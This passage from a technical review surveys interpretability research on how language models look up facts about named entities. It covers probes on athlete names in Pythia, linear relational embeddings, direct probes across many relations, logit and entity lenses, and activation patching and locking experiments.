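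The sum $x$ contains both names, but a linear probe cannot in general read a sport from it. Suppose the model has to classify four players. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, and two invented players, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, play baseball. The probe gives each first name and each surname a score and adds the two scores, with a positive total meaning basketball and a negative total meaning baseball.

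| Name | Sport | Linear score | "Michael" AND "Jordan" | "Tim" AND "Duncan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | $m + j$ | 1 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | basketball | $t + d$ | 0 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan (invented) | baseball | $m + d$ | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan (invented) | baseball | $t + j$ | 0 | 0 |

The two basketball scores add up to $m + j + t + d$, and so do the two baseball scores. The first pair should both be positive and the second pair both negative, so the same total would have to be above and below zero. No choice of scores can do this. (Any constant in the probe can go into the surname scores, so it doesn't help.)

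A neuron can solve the problem by computing a Boolean AND, activating only when both tokens are present. One such neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{michael} + \text{jordan} - 1)$, where each input is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ for Michael Jordan and $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ for Michael Duncan. The last two columns of the table show this neuron and a similar one for Tim Duncan. If the layer adds their outputs to a "basketball" direction, a linear probe can separate all four players.

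The lookup is therefore a table whose entries are combinations of tokens. The state after layer 1 already contains both names, so a linear probe that does poorly there but succeeds after layer 6 has detected the result of the lookup.

### The search for a mechanism

Pythia probably doesn't reserve one neuron for each athlete. The team expected it to use superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Under their simplest hypothesis, single-step detokenization, many neurons each compute an AND directly on the name tokens, and together they write out every fact the model has stored about the person. All three predictions the team derived from this hypothesis failed.

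If every neuron works directly from the name, the five MLPs should not depend on each other's outputs. But when Google DeepMind's researchers cut the connections between pairs of MLPs by substituting average values, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. They consider this weak evidence on its own, because later layers might rely on layer 2 only for a fixed rescaling of the tokens.

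The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about one person. The team collected nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his shirt number (23), his NBA draft year and his role in *Space Jam*. At the "Jordan" token, they removed each neuron in layers 2 to 6, one at a time, and recorded how the probability of each answer changed. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between his draft year (1984) and his Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both are years. So different facts seem to depend on different neurons at the name. The experiment did not test whether a linear probe could read all nine facts there.

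The third prediction was that the neurons feeding the attention heads compute the AND themselves. To test it, the team defined a measure called non-linear excess, which is a neuron's activation on "Michael Jordan", minus its average activations on other Jordans and on other Michaels, plus its average activation on people with neither name. An AND gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, while a neuron that adds up evidence from the two tokens gives 0. For the median neuron, about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron's own activation function. Most of it was already present in the input, so earlier layers must have started combining the names.

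The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", allows for such intermediate steps. Under this hypothesis, the first few MLPs scramble each name into a vector nearly unrelated to that of any other name, even one that shares a token, and later MLPs match these vectors to sports. Scrambling would solve the problem in the four-player example. A neuron that reads the plain sum and fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for at least one of the invented players, but if each name has its own unrelated vector, a neuron can fire for only the two real players.

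The pure form of this hypothesis failed too. It predicts that the sport is unreadable until the lookup begins, but probes trained on 80% of the athletes and tested on the rest improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with one larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The early MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, whereas pure scrambling would produce similar outputs for both. However, the MLPs did break up the additive structure of the names. By the team's measure, most of their outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing it completely. The researchers think a mixed version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, may be partly right, but they found it very hard to falsify.

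One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, does have a recognisable role. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, roughly equivalent to lowering the typical probability of the right answer from 85% to 75%. Part of its function is to amplify a baseball signal that is already present. It also fires on "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", so it is not purely a baseball neuron.

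### Why there may be nothing simpler to find

After these failures, the team asked what a successful explanation could have looked like. Google DeepMind's fourth post distinguishes memorisation from generalisation. In a generalisation task, past examples help with new ones, so the network can use features that many examples share, such as edges in image classification. Past examples don't help with pure memorisation, so knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little use for naming Donovan Mitchell's team.

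If an intermediate layer represented a simple property of names that helped to determine the answer, one could use that property to predict the answer for new names, and the task would not be pure memorisation. The intermediate states of a pure lookup can therefore contain only features of individual examples, arbitrary mixtures of those features, and shared properties that are irrelevant to the answer, such as "the first name is George". One can always describe a neuron by listing its activation for each athlete, but this only restates the lookup table.

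Sport falls short of this ideal case because surnames give some hint of it, and the cultural origin of a name may too. The authors call such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compare them to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be learned separately. A model could represent the rules of thumb in a form that researchers can interpret. The authors judge that these rules alone would be far less accurate than Pythia, so the model must still rely mostly on lookup. They also trained small networks on random labels for pairs of numbers and found them no easier to interpret, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

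None of this stops a probe from working, because the probe reads a state to which the MLPs have already added the answer. We can therefore tell that a lookup has happened without understanding how it works. Nanda and colleagues recommend studying factual recall this way, treating the early layers as a closed box and examining what they produce and how later layers use it.

### From athletes to other entities

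The broader proposal, the multi-token embedding hypothesis, is that the early MLPs produce a vector for the whole entity at the last token of a known multi-token name, just as the embedding table does for a single token. Different linear directions in that vector would represent different attributes, so separate probes could read Michael Jordan's sport and team from the same vector.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they extrapolated this from the athlete study, though they consider earlier work broadly supportive. They expect it to hold when a model recognises an entity and recalls its attributes, but are less confident about facts that take several steps of reasoning or have a richer structure. Reviewing the project later, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" relative to the original aim. He still listed the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall that he trusts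 most, though he acknowledged that he is biased.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a later paper by an independent group, tested whether the identified components are enough to produce the answer. It kept the connections in a version of the circuit and replaced the values on all the others. When the replacement values came from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit got 0% of the answers right. It did far better with average values. The other athlete's values carry information about that athlete's sport, which was enough to override the circuit every time.

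The paper does not treat this as refuting the lookup account, because the original study set out to locate factual recall, not to isolate a complete circuit. auto_circuit's *Sports players official*, which documents a software reimplementation, acknowledges that the exact set of connections is also open to interpretation. Still, the result suggests that information about the sport also travels outside the components the original study identified, which fits later evidence that models spread the lookup over redundant layers.

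The main uncertainty is how far the finding applies beyond these athletes. Pythia 2.8B is a small model from 2023, and the sample contains only athletes whose sport the model named confidently. Sport has only three possible values here, so a probe needs to separate the states into just three groups. An attribute such as a person's mother has almost as many values as there are people, so a probe has hardly any examples of each value to learn from. Sport is also what most athletes are known for, and some attributes are easier than others for a probe to read at the name.

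## Reading many attributes, with and without naming the relation

The athlete study tested one attribute with three possible values. To find out what else a model retrieves at a name, researchers need readouts that cover dozens of relations, including some whose answers differ for almost every entity. One approach uses a separate linear map for each relation, such as the instrument a musician plays or a person's place of birth, but it can find only the relations the researcher chose to look for. Another approach treats every entity the same way and lists the words that the state at the name promotes. This shows which attributes stand out, but it may miss an attribute that the state contains in a less obvious form.

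### A map taken from the model's own derivatives

The linear relational embedding (LRE) comes from work by Paccanaro and Hinton around 2000. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found a way to extract an LRE from a transformer without training anything.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model GPT-J completes with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the state at "Davis" after some middle layer, and let $o$ be the last-layer state at "the", from which the model predicts the next word. If the rest of the prompt, $c$, stays fixed, the layers in between compute a function $o = F(s, c)$. This function is nonlinear in general, but for a single relation it may be close to an affine map. In that case its derivative at one musician also predicts its value at another:

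$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J\,(s - s_0), \qquad J = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in $o$ changes with one number in $s$. Suppose $s_0$ is Davis's state and the researcher wants the answer for the tuba player Carol Jantsch. The researcher subtracts his state from hers, multiplies the result by $J$, adds his $o$, and applies the unembedding. If the approximation is good, the top word is "tuba".

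A Jacobian from a single musician is noisy, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight examples of each relation:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i, \qquad b = \operatorname{mean}_i\,\big[F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

The constant $\beta$ is there because the averaged derivatives underestimate how far $o$ moves when $s$ changes. A likely cause is layer normalisation, which rescales states inside the model. Rohweder and colleagues apply $\beta$ slightly differently, in a way that makes its role easier to see:

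$$\operatorname{mean}_i\,\big[F(s_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every subject, so if it dominates, the map gives the same answer for nearly all of them. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on how this subject differs from the reference subjects.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, keeping only facts that the model got right. For each relation, they searched for the best layer and repeated the estimate 24 times with different sets of eight examples. They mainly measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model have the same top answer. In 48% of the relations, the LRE matched the model for more than half of the subjects. Other relations had no faithful LRE at any layer, even though GPT-J answered them correctly. Most of these relations had people or companies as answers.

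Applying the unembedding directly to $s$ gave low faithfulness, even after adding a constant vector to $s$, so the matrix $W$ is necessary. A linear regression fitted to the same eight examples was also less faithful than the LRE, presumably because each example gives the regression only one input and one output, while a Jacobian contains a whole matrix of information about the model. An LRE computed from the name's embedding was much less faithful than one computed from a middle layer. The early layers must therefore have added information at the name, or at least made the information already there easier for a linear map to use.

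One can also run an LRE backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one takes the final state $o'$ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and solves for the change in Davis's state that should produce it:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

In practice $W$ is nearly singular, so Hernandez and colleagues used a low-rank approximation to its inverse. When they tuned the layer and rank for edit success, the success rate correlated strongly with faithfulness across relations (0.84). The edits usually succeeded more often than the LRE matched the model's answer. A linear map can therefore identify a direction that later layers respond to, even for a relation where it often fails to predict the model's answer.

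### What the query contributes to an LRE

A faithful LRE is weaker evidence of precomputation than a direct probe, which is trained only on states at names and the correct answers. The query affects the estimate of an LRE in two ways. First, Hernandez and colleagues put the other seven solved examples before each name, which reveals the relation in advance. Second, every Jacobian is computed through the words "plays the" and the later layers at the final token. $W$ therefore describes what the model does after the query as well as what the state contained before it.

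The LRE uses the same $W$ and $b$ for every musician, and they contain no entry for a musician who was not among the eight. If they give "tuba" for Jantsch, her state must differ from other musicians' states in a way that corresponds to her instrument. The LRE does not show whether this difference would have been there without the examples, or how much of the conversion into an answer the later layers perform.

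Hernandez and colleagues tried removing the relation's wording. They replaced lines such as "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball" with "LeBron James basketball", and ended the prompt with a bare name. With the original wording, the LRE for sport was faithful from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, then deteriorated sharply. Without that wording, faithfulness kept rising in the later layers. This fits the idea that the last layers at a name prepare the next word, since only in the shortened prompt is that word the sport. But examples such as "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis" still make the relation obvious, so the shortened prompt doesn't test what the model looks up from a name alone.

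Another experiment shows that an LRE can do more than repeat the model's output. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked for the capital. Across 11,891 prompts, the model's top answer was the true one only 2% of the time, but an LRE applied at the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases. GPT-J's state at "England" therefore often still favoured "London", even when the model was about to output "Oslo". However, each prompt had already mentioned capitals before the last "England", so the experiment cannot show that the model retrieves capitals without being asked about them.

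An unfaithful LRE is also hard to interpret. The attribute may be missing from the state. Or it may be there in linear form, but the later layers process it nonlinearly, so the derivatives give a poor map. Eight examples may also be too few.

### Direct probes for 42 relations

Ravfogel and colleagues trained direct probes on a much larger scale, using five models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4) and 4,610 entities (people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages). They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, compile the facts and told it to leave out any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute.

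For each relation $r$ and each layer, they fitted an affine map from the state $s$ at the name to $u_a$, the unembedding row for the first token of the answer. Training minimised

$$1 - \cos\big(W_r s + b_r,\; u_a\big)$$

on 80% of the entities, and the other 20% served for testing. The matrix $W_r$ was a product of two smaller matrices and had rank at most 512. To get an answer, the researchers compared the probe's output with the unembedding row of every token in the vocabulary. This is a harder task than choosing among three sports, since random guessing would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. It also means that the probe can in principle produce an answer that no training entity had, which a classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot do.

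They report two scores. Hits@1 is the share of test entities for which the correct token ranks first. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit for near misses, by averaging one divided by the rank of the correct token. Suppose that the correct tokens for three people rank 1st, 2nd and 10th. Hits@1 is 1/3, or 0.33, and the MRR is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 0.53$$

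An MRR of 0.5 can mean that the correct token is always ranked second, or that it is ranked first half the time and far down the list otherwise. Reporting Hits@1 as well helps tell these cases apart.

The table averages the results over the five models. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any layer has run.

| Category | Entities | Relations | MRR at layer 0 | MRR at best layer | Hits@1 at best layer |
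|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 1,312 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Programming languages | 328 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Films | 442 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

For people, the fair baseline for the 0.69 is the layer 0 score of 0.44, which already reflects hints in the names and a preference for common answers. The layers therefore contribute 0.25. They contribute only 0.10 for programming languages, perhaps because many of these names are short, like "Python", and a single token's embedding can already hold facts about what it names.

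The best-layer scores are probably a little too high. Ravfogel and colleagues describe only a training set and a validation set, so they presumably chose the best layer on the same entities they scored. According to the paper's text, they read the last token of the name, but according to the caption to these results, they averaged over all its tokens. This affects what the layer-0 score means, because an average includes hints from the first name as well as the surname.

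On the other hand, some of the probes' errors may occur because the model never learned the facts. To address this, the second experiment used T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with facts from the Wikidata database, and kept only facts for which the correct first token was among the model's top three predictions.

On T-REx, Hits@1 at the best layer was between 0.53 and 0.55 for the three models tested (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B). For roughly half of the known facts in this sample, one matrix per relation was enough to get from the name to the first token of the answer. Always giving the most common answer would have scored between 0.14 and 0.18. The scores cannot be used to rank the models because each model had its own set of known facts, but they show that the first result did not depend on Claude's choice of entities.

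All these scores count only the first token of the answer. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, decoded whole names instead. They trained a linear map from the state of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, to the state of the entity that answers the query, here France. They then inserted the mapped state into the model's input, along with a learned vector that prompts the model to write out the entity's name. With only 50 training examples, this produced exactly the right country for 74% of test landmarks. So a linear map can recover the complete answer, at least for this relation. Averaging the states over the tokens of the name made the results worse, unlike in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments.

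### Differences between models, layers and phrasings

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* compares an LRE with a direct probe on the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The probe reads the model's state after text that contains no query. It is trained to predict the full set of probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers when it does receive the query. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and needs no correct answers because the target is the model's own output.

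Each text was a sentence, and the queries were about its language, its tense, whether it was subjective and whether it was true. All of these except truth can be determined from the sentence itself, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about recall of stored facts.

In the middle layers, the direct probe reproduced both models' answers for tense and truth with F1 scores of 0.90 or higher. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) For language, it scored 0.98 in Llama but only 0.62 in Gemma. The LRE came close to the direct probe for truth but failed for the other three properties, so an unfaithful LRE is poor evidence that a state lacks an attribute. Estimating an LRE for one layer also took about 30 minutes, while running the direct probe on all layers took about 40.

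The results also varied by layer. In Llama, a probe could read language and tense from the early layers, while scores for subjectivity and truth peaked in the middle layers.

To test the effect of phrasing, the experimenters translated the question about language. In Gemma, asking in Spanish or Italian lowered the probe's score by 12.5 points on average. In Llama, only Italian changed the score, by 6.7 points. They also asked about truth with three pairs of labels: "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", and "Yes" and "No". Llama's scores hardly changed, while Gemma's varied considerably, especially in early layers. The probe read the sentence without the query, so its input was the same for every wording and only the answers it had to match changed. The model may answer some versions of the question less consistently, so a lower score for one phrasing does not mean that the state contains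 less information.

Gemma's answers about subjectivity illustrate a different trap. The model gave almost the same probabilities to every sentence, so a probe could match them with a constant and learn nothing from the state. The paper measures this with a collapse score:

$$1 - H(\bar{p}) + \overline{H(p)}$$

$H$ is entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and bars mark averages over sentences. If a model is always certain but its answers are evenly spread, the average distribution $\bar{p}$ has entropy 1, each sentence's distribution has entropy 0, and the score is 0. If the model gives the same distribution every time, the two entropies are equal and the score is 1. Gemma scored 0.91 on subjectivity. The same check would be useful for entities, because a model that answers "actor" for nearly everyone would make occupation look easy to decode.

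### Counting related words at the name

All the methods so far require the relation to be specified. The logit lens is the simplest readout that does not. It applies the unembedding to a state in the middle of the network, as if it were the final one, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the tokens read from GPT-J's layer 22 state at the last token of his name included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

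Geva and colleagues turned such lists into a score, the attributes rate. For each subject they used a search algorithm to retrieve Wikipedia paragraphs about it, split these into tokens, and removed common words and word fragments. The rest is a set $A$ of words associated with the subject. If $T$ is the set of 50 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest, then

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A|}{|T|}$$

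For example, if 23 of the 50 tokens for Joe Montana occur in the retrieved paragraphs, the rate is 46%.

At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It was much lower at the subject's first token, the token after the subject, and the end of the prompt. Averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Geva and colleagues traced most of the increase to the early MLPs.

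This was early evidence that models add a lot of information at a name, but it is weak evidence about any particular attribute. The rate measures association, and associated words may not be correct attributes. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rate also doesn't depend on which attribute is queried later, so Joe Montana's rate is the same whether the query is about his sport or his mother. The prompts came from CounterFact, so a query before the name may account for some of the related words.

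The logit lens finds an attribute only if the state already points in the output direction for the attribute's word. A probe can also find attributes that the model stores in other directions, because it can first rotate the state with a matrix.

### The entity lens

The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues applies a matrix first, as an LRE does, but names no relation. (Morand and colleagues had already used the same name for a different tool, which makes the model write out the name of whichever entity a state represents.)

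It starts from a neutral prompt, "{} is known for", with the entity's name in the gap. The researchers take several reference entities of the same type, such as other countries if the subject is a country. For each reference entity $i$ they compute the Jacobian $J_i$ of the final state at "for" with respect to the state at the name. The lens then applies the average of these Jacobians to the state $s_e$ of the entity of interest. It comes in two versions:

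$$\text{NEL}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[J_i\, s_e], \qquad \text{CEL}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[J_i\,(s_e - s_i)]$$

The unembedding turns either result into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Unlike an LRE, the lens has no constant term, and it needs no $\beta$ because multiplying its output by a constant would not change the ranking.

The non-contrastive version, NEL, includes whatever the entity shares with others of its type. The contrastive version, CEL, subtracts the reference entities and so favours what is distinctive. For Russia, CEL was meant to produce words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" rather than "Europe".

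Subtraction can also remove the answer. Rohweder and colleagues tested both versions on 61 native speakers of French and recorded the median rank of the token "French". With CEL, the rank was 47th when none of the eight reference people were French speakers, 115th when four were, and 665th when all eight were. With NEL, it was between 55th and 82nd for the same reference sets. For people with other native languages, the eight French speakers were the best reference set for CEL. No set of reference entities suits every attribute, so the researchers prefer NEL, although their headline result uses CEL.

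The name comes first in the prompt, so the words "is known for" cannot influence the state $s_e$, but they do affect the Jacobians, which are computed through them. This biases the lens towards what an entity is noted for. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode someone's gender well even though nobody is known for their gender.

### From ranks to a score for each relation

To see whether the lens finds a relation's answers, the researchers first ask the model. They give it eight solved examples of the relation and then the new subject, and record its top answer, $m_e$. They look up the rank of $m_e$ in the lens's ordering of the vocabulary, and score the relation as

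$$A_r = -\operatorname{median}_e\, \log_{10} \operatorname{rank}(m_e)$$

Suppose a relation has three subjects and the lens ranks the model's answers for them 4th, 60th and 3,000th. The logarithms are 0.60, 1.78 and 3.48. The median is 1.78, so the score is −1.78. A perfect score is 0, and each unit below that means the answer typically ranks ten times lower. Because the score uses the median, it would not change if the third answer ranked 90,000th.

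Among the 28 relations tested in OLMo-3-7B, the best score was −0.48, a typical rank of 3, and the worst was −4.50, a typical rank of about 32,000. The lens is therefore a poor substitute for a relation-specific map. For example, it placed presidents' years of birth at a typical rank of about 28,000, yet an LRE for that relation agreed with the model 74% of the time.

The lens is good at predicting which relations have faithful LREs. The CEL score and faithfulness had a Spearman correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean that they rank the relations identically. The lens used a single layer, 17, for all relations, and it used no relation prompts or answers. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability depends largely on what the subject's state already contains, and less on the relation.

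They checked several other explanations. One was object cardinality, the average number of entities that share one value, which ranged from 1 to 189. It could matter because an LRE's task is easier when there are few possible answers, but controlling for it raised the correlation slightly, to 0.76. Controlling for the frequency of the answer tokens made almost no difference. Leaving out all relations about one type of entity at a time, such as people, gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

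They also checked whether the lens reflects what the model tends to say. They had the model continue "{} is best known for" and a similar prompt about facts, and counted how often the correct answer appeared in the generated text. Across 14 relations, this frequency correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the correct answer in its top five.

With only 28 relations, though, a few can change the correlation a lot. It was 0.42 before the researchers fixed the scoring of the two relations about presidents' years, where the "answer" was only a space.

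### Results across seven models

The lens score correlated positively with LRE faithfulness in all seven models that Rohweder and colleagues tested, but the strength varied. The table gives the Spearman correlation for each readout.

| Model | Entity lens (CEL) | Entity lens (NEL) | Logit lens | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
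| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.10 |

The plain logit lens beat both versions of the entity lens in Qwen3 8B Base and GPT-J and matched them in Mistral. It was of little use in OLMo and Pythia. These are point estimates from fewer than thirty relations, so small differences between columns are not meaningful. Rohweder and colleagues found no reliable difference between CEL and NEL in any model.

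The attributes rate predicted nothing useful, and in Gemma and OLMo the correlation was clearly negative. This is not very surprising, because the rate doesn't depend on the relation's answer and so can differ between two relations only if they involve different entities.

In Qwen3 8B Base, the researchers tried other wordings as well as adding a newline before the name. "Information about {}:" gave a correlation of 0.70, so the phrase "is known for" is not essential.

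The comparison is weakened by the similarity between the entity lens and the LRE. Both multiply the state at the name by averaged Jacobians from the same model, and both scores use the model's own answers. A relation might do well on both partly because derivatives approximate the model well for those entities, whatever the state contains. The logit lens uses no derivatives, so this objection does not apply to its high correlations in Qwen3 8B Base and Mistral. The objection remains for OLMo, where the logit lens reached only 0.21. Comparing lens scores with the accuracy of directly trained probes on bare names would help to settle it.

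The lens is also much more informative about relations than about individual facts. Within each relation, Rohweder and colleagues compared how highly the lens and the LRE ranked the answer for each subject. The median correlation was only 0.24, and for some relations it was negative, partly because of the ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens in the dataset. A good lens score for sport therefore suggests that a linear map can read most athletes' sports at their names, but it is little help in predicting whether the map can do so for Michael Jordan.

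## Testing whether the subject token holds the answer or only the entity's identity

To test whether the model uses the information a probe decodes from the state at an athlete's name, Google DeepMind's team patched only the sport-related part of that state. Activation patching more commonly replaces the entire state at the name with the state from another run. These whole-state results are easy to misread as evidence about when a lookup happens.

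Replacing the state at the subject token can change a model's answer even if the new state only identifies the entity and does not contain the answer. For example, when a researcher runs the prompt "The capital of France is" and replaces the state at "France" with the state at "Japan" from a second prompt, the model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo". If the researcher makes the swap at the embedding, before any layer has run, the model processes exactly the sentence "The capital of Japan is". It then answers "Tokyo" if it knows the capital, whether or not the embedding holds any information about Tokyo, because it can look up the capital at any later point.

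The same ambiguity remains at higher layers. A successful swap shows that the state distinguishes Japan from France and that later layers respond to the difference. The state could contain the capital itself, or only the country's identity, from which the model later works out the capital.

### Swapping the whole state

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) ran this test on four models with 28 to 36 layers (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2). The prompts came from eight families, including capitals, languages, past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols. Agarwal compared a swap at the entity's token with a swap at the final token for 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different entities.

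In early and middle layers, the swap at the entity's token produced the other entity's answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while the swap at the final token did so in about 2.4% (two of 83 pairs). In late layers, the swap succeeded in 2 to 4% of cases at the entity's token and 88 to 97% at the final token. This reversal occurred around layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B and at layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B.

These results support a claim about when information moves. Until the reversal, the information that decides between "Paris" and "Tokyo" is still at the country's name, and later positions have not taken enough of it to determine the answer. Agarwal goes further and describes the delay at the final token as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". His experiment does not establish this if "knowledge" means the capital, because we would expect high success in the earliest layers even if the model computed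 every capital after the query.

A swap that works in a later layer is somewhat stronger evidence that the model has already looked up the answer, because fewer layers remain for a later lookup. In Qwen2.5-3B, the swap at the name still works a few layers before the end of the network. If the state there contained only "Japan", the remaining layers would have to both retrieve the country and find its capital. That seems less likely than an earlier lookup, but the experiment does not rule it out.

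### Freezing the state at the name

When a researcher swaps a state at an early layer, the remaining layers keep processing it at the name. Hochman and colleagues avoid this part of the problem with a freezing method they call activation locking, which stops all further processing there.

Across 2,000 prompts per model, the earliest sufficient layer averaged 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, though some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20. Locking a state from before the sufficient layer makes the model fail. In the paper's illustration, locking "Angela Merkel" too early changes the answer to "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" from "German" to a generic word such as "The".

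So the early layers do something necessary at the name, but it need not be the lookup. Nearly all the names (1,972 of the 2,000 for Llama) had more than one token, and the model has to combine "Angela" and "Merkel" before it can identify her. Locking also doesn't affect the positions after the name, which still pass through every layer. At those positions, the model could use her identity from the frozen state to work out "German". The mean of 4.61 therefore marks where the necessary work at the name ends, not the layer where "German" first appears. And since most of these prompts put the query first, finding "German" in the frozen state would not show that the model had looked it up unprompted.

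### Which layers does the work at the name need?

Hochman and colleagues also asked whether the model needs every layer up to that point. They took interfering states from a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that can build a sufficient state for Merkel while all the layers between them hold Gates's states. A path is minimal if removing any layer makes it fail, so a fact can have several minimal paths of different lengths.

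The search is greedy. In the example, locking first shows that no further processing is needed after layer 9. The algorithm then looks for the furthest layer to which it can send Merkel's embedding directly. A jump to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English", but a jump to layer 4 works, so layer 4 joins the path. The longest successful jump from there is to layer 8.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
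|---|---|---|
| Mean path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

To find the alternative paths, they dropped the requirement that the path end by the layer found with locking, which let the search make longer jumps and use deeper layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, they could join the beginning of the original path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

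This redundancy makes disabling layers a less reliable way to find where a lookup happens. A model may still answer correctly without layer 5 even if that layer performs the lookup in a normal run, because deeper layers can take over. The greedy search also misses many combinations, so these figures probably understate the redundancy. However, Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use the alternative paths in a normal run.

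The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the interference. When the skipped layers held a copy of Merkel's most recent state instead of Gates's states, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average, up from 13.93, while the original paths hardly changed.

### Does the name end up with one complete record?

If the enrichment account is right, one might expect the early layers to produce a single finished record of the entity that later layers only have to read. Hochman and colleagues tested this by moving the state at the end of a path into runs that otherwise contained the other entity. The table shows how often the model then failed to give the right answer for the original paths.

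| Intervention at the name | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Build the finished state, then overwrite it with the other entity's states in all later layers | 99.50% | 99.40% |
| Put the finished state in all later layers, with the other entity's states below | 44.50% | 56.05% |
| Put the finished state in the path's layers and all later layers, with the other entity's states in the skipped ones | 34.45% | 53.20% |
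| Put the finished state in every layer | 37.00% | 62.65% |

The first row shows that the model needs the finished state or the states that follow from it. The second shows that the finished state alone is often not enough. Locking the same state always works, by definition, but it leaves Merkel's own earlier states in place. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model often uses those earlier states too, so the information it needs from the name is spread over several layers.

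The failure rates may exaggerate this. In the second test, later positions have already read Gates's states in the lower layers, and this information may conflict with what they read about Merkel in the higher layers. The last test removes Gates entirely, but it gives the earliest layers a kind of state they never receive in normal use. Neither test can fully distinguish failures caused by missing information from failures caused by disruption. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that one vector at one layer holds everything the rest of the model needs.

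A further test identified which layers on a path must pass information to later positions, rather than only transform the state at the name. At least one such layer appeared in 50.1% of the original paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen. In about 15% of all paths, later positions needed the right entity's information as early as layer 0. This surprised Hochman and colleagues, who did not expect the attribute to exist yet. One explanation is that later positions sometimes read the name and do part of the lookup themselves, as the on-demand account predicts.

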